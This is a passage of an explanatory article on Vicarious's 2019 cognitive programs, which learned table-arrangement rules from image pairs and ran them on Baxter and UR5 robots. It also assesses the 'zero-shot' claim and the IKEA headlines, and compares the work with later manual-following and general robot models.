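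The perfect score therefore mainly shows that the vision hierarchy coped with unfamiliar textures and backgrounds, and that a few image pairs were enough to rule out coincidences like the one with the yellow triangle. The score is a little surprising for "move the left-most object to the top", because the program the search found only approximates "left-most". Perhaps no test scene exposed the difference, or perhaps the researchers' own program, which they presumably used to work out the right answers, relied on the same approximation. Vicarious published the test images, the learned programs and the search code, so outsiders could investigate such questions.

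### The same programs on two robots

The researchers ran some of the programs on a Baxter robot from Rethink Robotics and a UR5 arm from Universal Robots without having to alter them. They gave the VCC an interface to the real world for taking in the scene and moving the hand. The rest of the machine stayed simulated.

A camera on the gripper photographs the table, and the same scene parser used for the diagrams turns the photograph into a list of objects, on which the program runs. For each instruction to move the hand, the interface converts the position in the VCC's flat workspace into the robot's coordinates, and a simple hand-coded controller moves the gripper there at a fixed height above the table. To grab an object, the gripper moves down and closes.

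Objects in the diagrams slide, but the robots lift them slightly and carry them. A moving object still stops at the first obstacle. In the ring task, that obstacle is a large circle that exists only on the imagination blackboard. The arm can't bump into it, so the VCC must calculate where the arm should stop.

The paper's figures and films show five concepts on the robots:

- arranging objects in a circle
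- stacking objects at the bottom left
- stacking objects vertically in place
- moving a yellow object to the bottom left corner and a green one to the top right
- moving the topmost object to the left and the blue one to the top

The researchers used foam blocks, fruit and household items. They varied the background and the number, type and position of the objects, and sometimes added objects unrelated to the task.

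In a sixth demonstration, a robot separates lemons from limes by moving yellow objects to the left and green ones to the right. It sorts only by colour, so it would put a green, unripe lemon with the limes. The search had failed to find a program for the whole task, so the researchers taught the two halves as separate concepts and ran one program after the other. This supports their claim that programs are easy to combine, although a person had to work out where to divide the task.

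The UR5 succeeded in more than 90% of trials and the Baxter in about 70%. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to objects slipping out of the gripper. They describe their Baxter as ageing, with a weaker gripper, imprecise movements and a blurry camera that had some dead pixels. Because the Baxter dropped objects more often, they tried most of the variations on the UR5, so the two percentages come from different sets of tests.

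A cognitive program could not have recovered from a dropped object, because it has no instruction for checking whether a grasp has worked or deciding whether to try again.

### How much "zero-shot" covers

"Zero-shot" usually means that a system performs a task without seeing any examples of it. Here, the system had several examples of each task as image pairs, and lacked only experience of the task on a robot. It also started with ready-made vision and movements written by engineers. The term is defensible, but it describes only the step from diagram to robot, not the whole process of learning a task.

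The choice of test scenes further limits what the success rates show. The researchers set up each scene so that the program would already produce the right result in the VCC's imagination, so the rates measure how often an arm could carry out a correct plan. Some selection was reasonable, since a program that moves yellow objects cannot be tested on a table without one. But this selection would also have excluded any scene that the vision hierarchy misread. Randomly placed objects would probably have led to more failures.

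The paper's main text also doesn't give the number of trials. Nineteen successes in 20 attempts and 190 in 200 would both count as "more than 90%", but the first result would be statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 75%, and the second with a rate no lower than about 91%. The researchers did not run an imitation-learning system on the same scenes for comparison.

### Headlines about furniture

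The day after the paper appeared, Corbett (2019) wrote in Fortune's *Hate Assembling IKEA Furniture?* that the robot could read visual manuals and build things from them, and suggested that it could save people from having to assemble IKEA furniture ever again. Science News' *These robots can follow how-to diagrams* was a little more careful, saying that robots "may soon" be able to do this. Robotics and Automation News (2019) joked that the work of instruction-manual writers would no longer go to waste, but added that reading the words was still some way off.

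The robots had rearranged loose objects on a flat table but had not joined any parts together, and the VCC has no instruction for rotating an object or driving a screw. Vicarious had written that a robot could "obviously" never assemble IKEA furniture without a great deal of hard coding and engineering. Journalists connected the work to IKEA, but so had Vicarious, which mentioned IKEA at the start of both its post and the paper's first paragraph.

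The comparison is also misleading because an IKEA manual shows one particular chair at every stage of assembly, whereas the VCC gets several examples of a general rule without the stages in between. The manual's reader has to match line drawings to real parts and see how they fit together in three dimensions, but hardly has to infer a general rule. A system could be very good at following such manuals and very bad at inferring rules from examples, or the reverse.

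Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues acknowledged the system's gaps and planned to add three-dimensional objects, reasoning about objects that partly hide one another, and a richer set of instructions, some of which the machine might learn for itself. They also wanted to represent properties such as an object's width or number of corners as small programs, and to let a teacher direct the machine's attention as well as its gaze. Vicarious added gravity, language and programs that can call themselves.

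Little of this seems to have happened, at least in public. The only published extension of the VCC appears to be the 2020 search by Sawyer and colleagues, who kept the same flat world, ran no robot tests and left three-dimensional space to future work. They estimated that their search would take under ten minutes to learn a task that sends eight objects to the four edges and four corners, compared with at least two days for the original search.

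A Vicarious product page cites the 2019 paper to support the claim that the company's technology had a "model of the world, causes & effects", which it said other machine-learning robotics companies lacked. Vicarious thus used the research in its marketing, but the citation doesn't show that any commercial robot ran cognitive programs.

### Inferring rules and following manuals

The 2019 system both inferred a rule from pictures and carried it out on a robot. Later researchers have mostly worked on these abilities separately. The coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI require only inferring the rule. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer's system for these puzzles combines a trained network with explicit programs. Because the programs are in Python, which can count and compare, they can express many rules that the VCC's instructions cannot. The system's score dates from 2025 and is weak evidence of what the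 strongest models can do now.

Tie, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Manual2Skill*, used two robot arms to assemble four real IKEA products from their manuals: a stool, a shelf, a chair and a box. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles both images and text, takes the manual and a photograph of the parts and produces a graph of which parts to join at each step. A second trained network predicts the position and orientation of each part, and a conventional motion planner works out a path for the arms. The system therefore combines trained networks for vision with an explicit plan for the order of assembly.

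Over ten trials per product, the robots completed between 60% and 85% of the steps on average. However, people helped by cropping the relevant drawings from the manual pages and pushing the parts together once the arms had brought them into place.

Tie and colleagues also ran the system with the correct position of every part supplied in advance, and it completed 72.5% to 90% of the steps. By this measure, about two-thirds of the missed steps came from later problems, such as poor grasps or having no collision-free path, rather than from misjudging where the parts belonged. Vicarious's robots had failed at a similar point, when they had the right plan but an object slipped out of the gripper.

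The group's next system, described in *Manual2Skill++* (Tie, Sun and colleagues, 2025), also had to work out the connectors. It identified every connection correctly in 49% of 85 assembly steps. The robotic part took place only in simulation, where 77% of attempts to make a connection in an IKEA chair succeeded. The chair needs 22 connections, so if each succeeded independently at that rate, with no second tries, the robot would complete the whole chair about three times in a thousand. The paper doesn't cite Vicarious's 2019 work, so the shared interest in diagrams is not evidence of influence.

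Robots can also learn the assembly movements themselves. *FurnitureVLA* (2026) describes a trained network that controls two arms to assemble a real IKEA chair, with magnets to hold the parts. It completed the first stage in 80% of attempts and the entire chair in 40%. The network does not work from a manual, but unlike a cognitive program, it can respond to a poor grip. When the robot held the seat badly, it sometimes opened its gripper, adjusted its position and tried again.

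Two other systems use images as a step between planning and movement. *ManualVLA* (2025) presents a trained network that generates a manual, a series of images leading towards the goal, and then follows it. The network has to fill in the stages between "before" and "after", much as the VCC does on its imagination blackboard, but without an explicit program. *BrickCraft* (2026) combines an explicit assembly plan with learned skills for placing toy bricks, and checks the result after each step.

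*JARVIS* (2026) takes the approach most like Vicarious's. It is a benchmark in which AI models read LEGO manuals and assemble the sets with a simulated robot arm. A trained model looks at the pictures and writes a Python program from ready-made robot commands, without demonstrations of the task. It writes one program, runs it and looks at the result, whereas the VCC searches through thousands or millions of candidate programs.

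The best of the nine models tested scored 17.39 out of 100, a score based on how many bricks the robot placed and how accurately it placed them. Scores fell quickly as the tasks grew longer. When the structure was still small, three leading models averaged 40 points for adding one or two bricks but only 18 for adding three to five. Several of the nine, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, were about a year old by then, and newer models may well do better.

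When the researchers replaced general robot commands with ones designed for assembly, the average score rose from 7.88 to 14.71. Vicarious had also tailored its commands to its tasks in 2019, designing an instruction set that kept the programs short. The AI models in *JARVIS* had trouble correcting mistakes. In 25 tasks where the researchers deliberately disturbed the assembly, the models' attempts to recover raised the average score by less than half a point.

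### Robots and unseen tasks

General robot models now attempt tasks without task-specific training, with far fewer hand-built components than the VCC needed. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) introduced a trained network that follows commands in ordinary language and recombines skills from different tasks, for example to operate an unfamiliar kitchen appliance. The network has no explicit program that a person can read. The paper reports success rates that are often above 90% on familiar tasks and 60–80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

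One of these tests used a two-armed robot built from the UR5e, a newer version of the arm in Vicarious's experiments. The robot folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, although Physical Intelligence had collected no folding data for it. Experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried the task by remote control on the same robot. A second network supplies pictures of intermediate goals as the robot works, so the system still uses images of a desired result, even though it also takes instructions in words.

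The 80% is lower than the UR5's 90% in 2019, but folding a soft T-shirt is much harder than carrying a foam block across a table, and Vicarious had selected scenes in which its plan was already correct. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model newer than π0.7, intended to be more dexterous, reliable and safe in real-world settings.

"Zero-shot" is also harder to verify for the newer models than for the VCC, which had no robot experience to draw on. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on so much varied data that its researchers find it hard to say which tasks are new to it. They suspect it often succeeds by "remixing" skills learned elsewhere, which they regard as the essence of this kind of generalisation.
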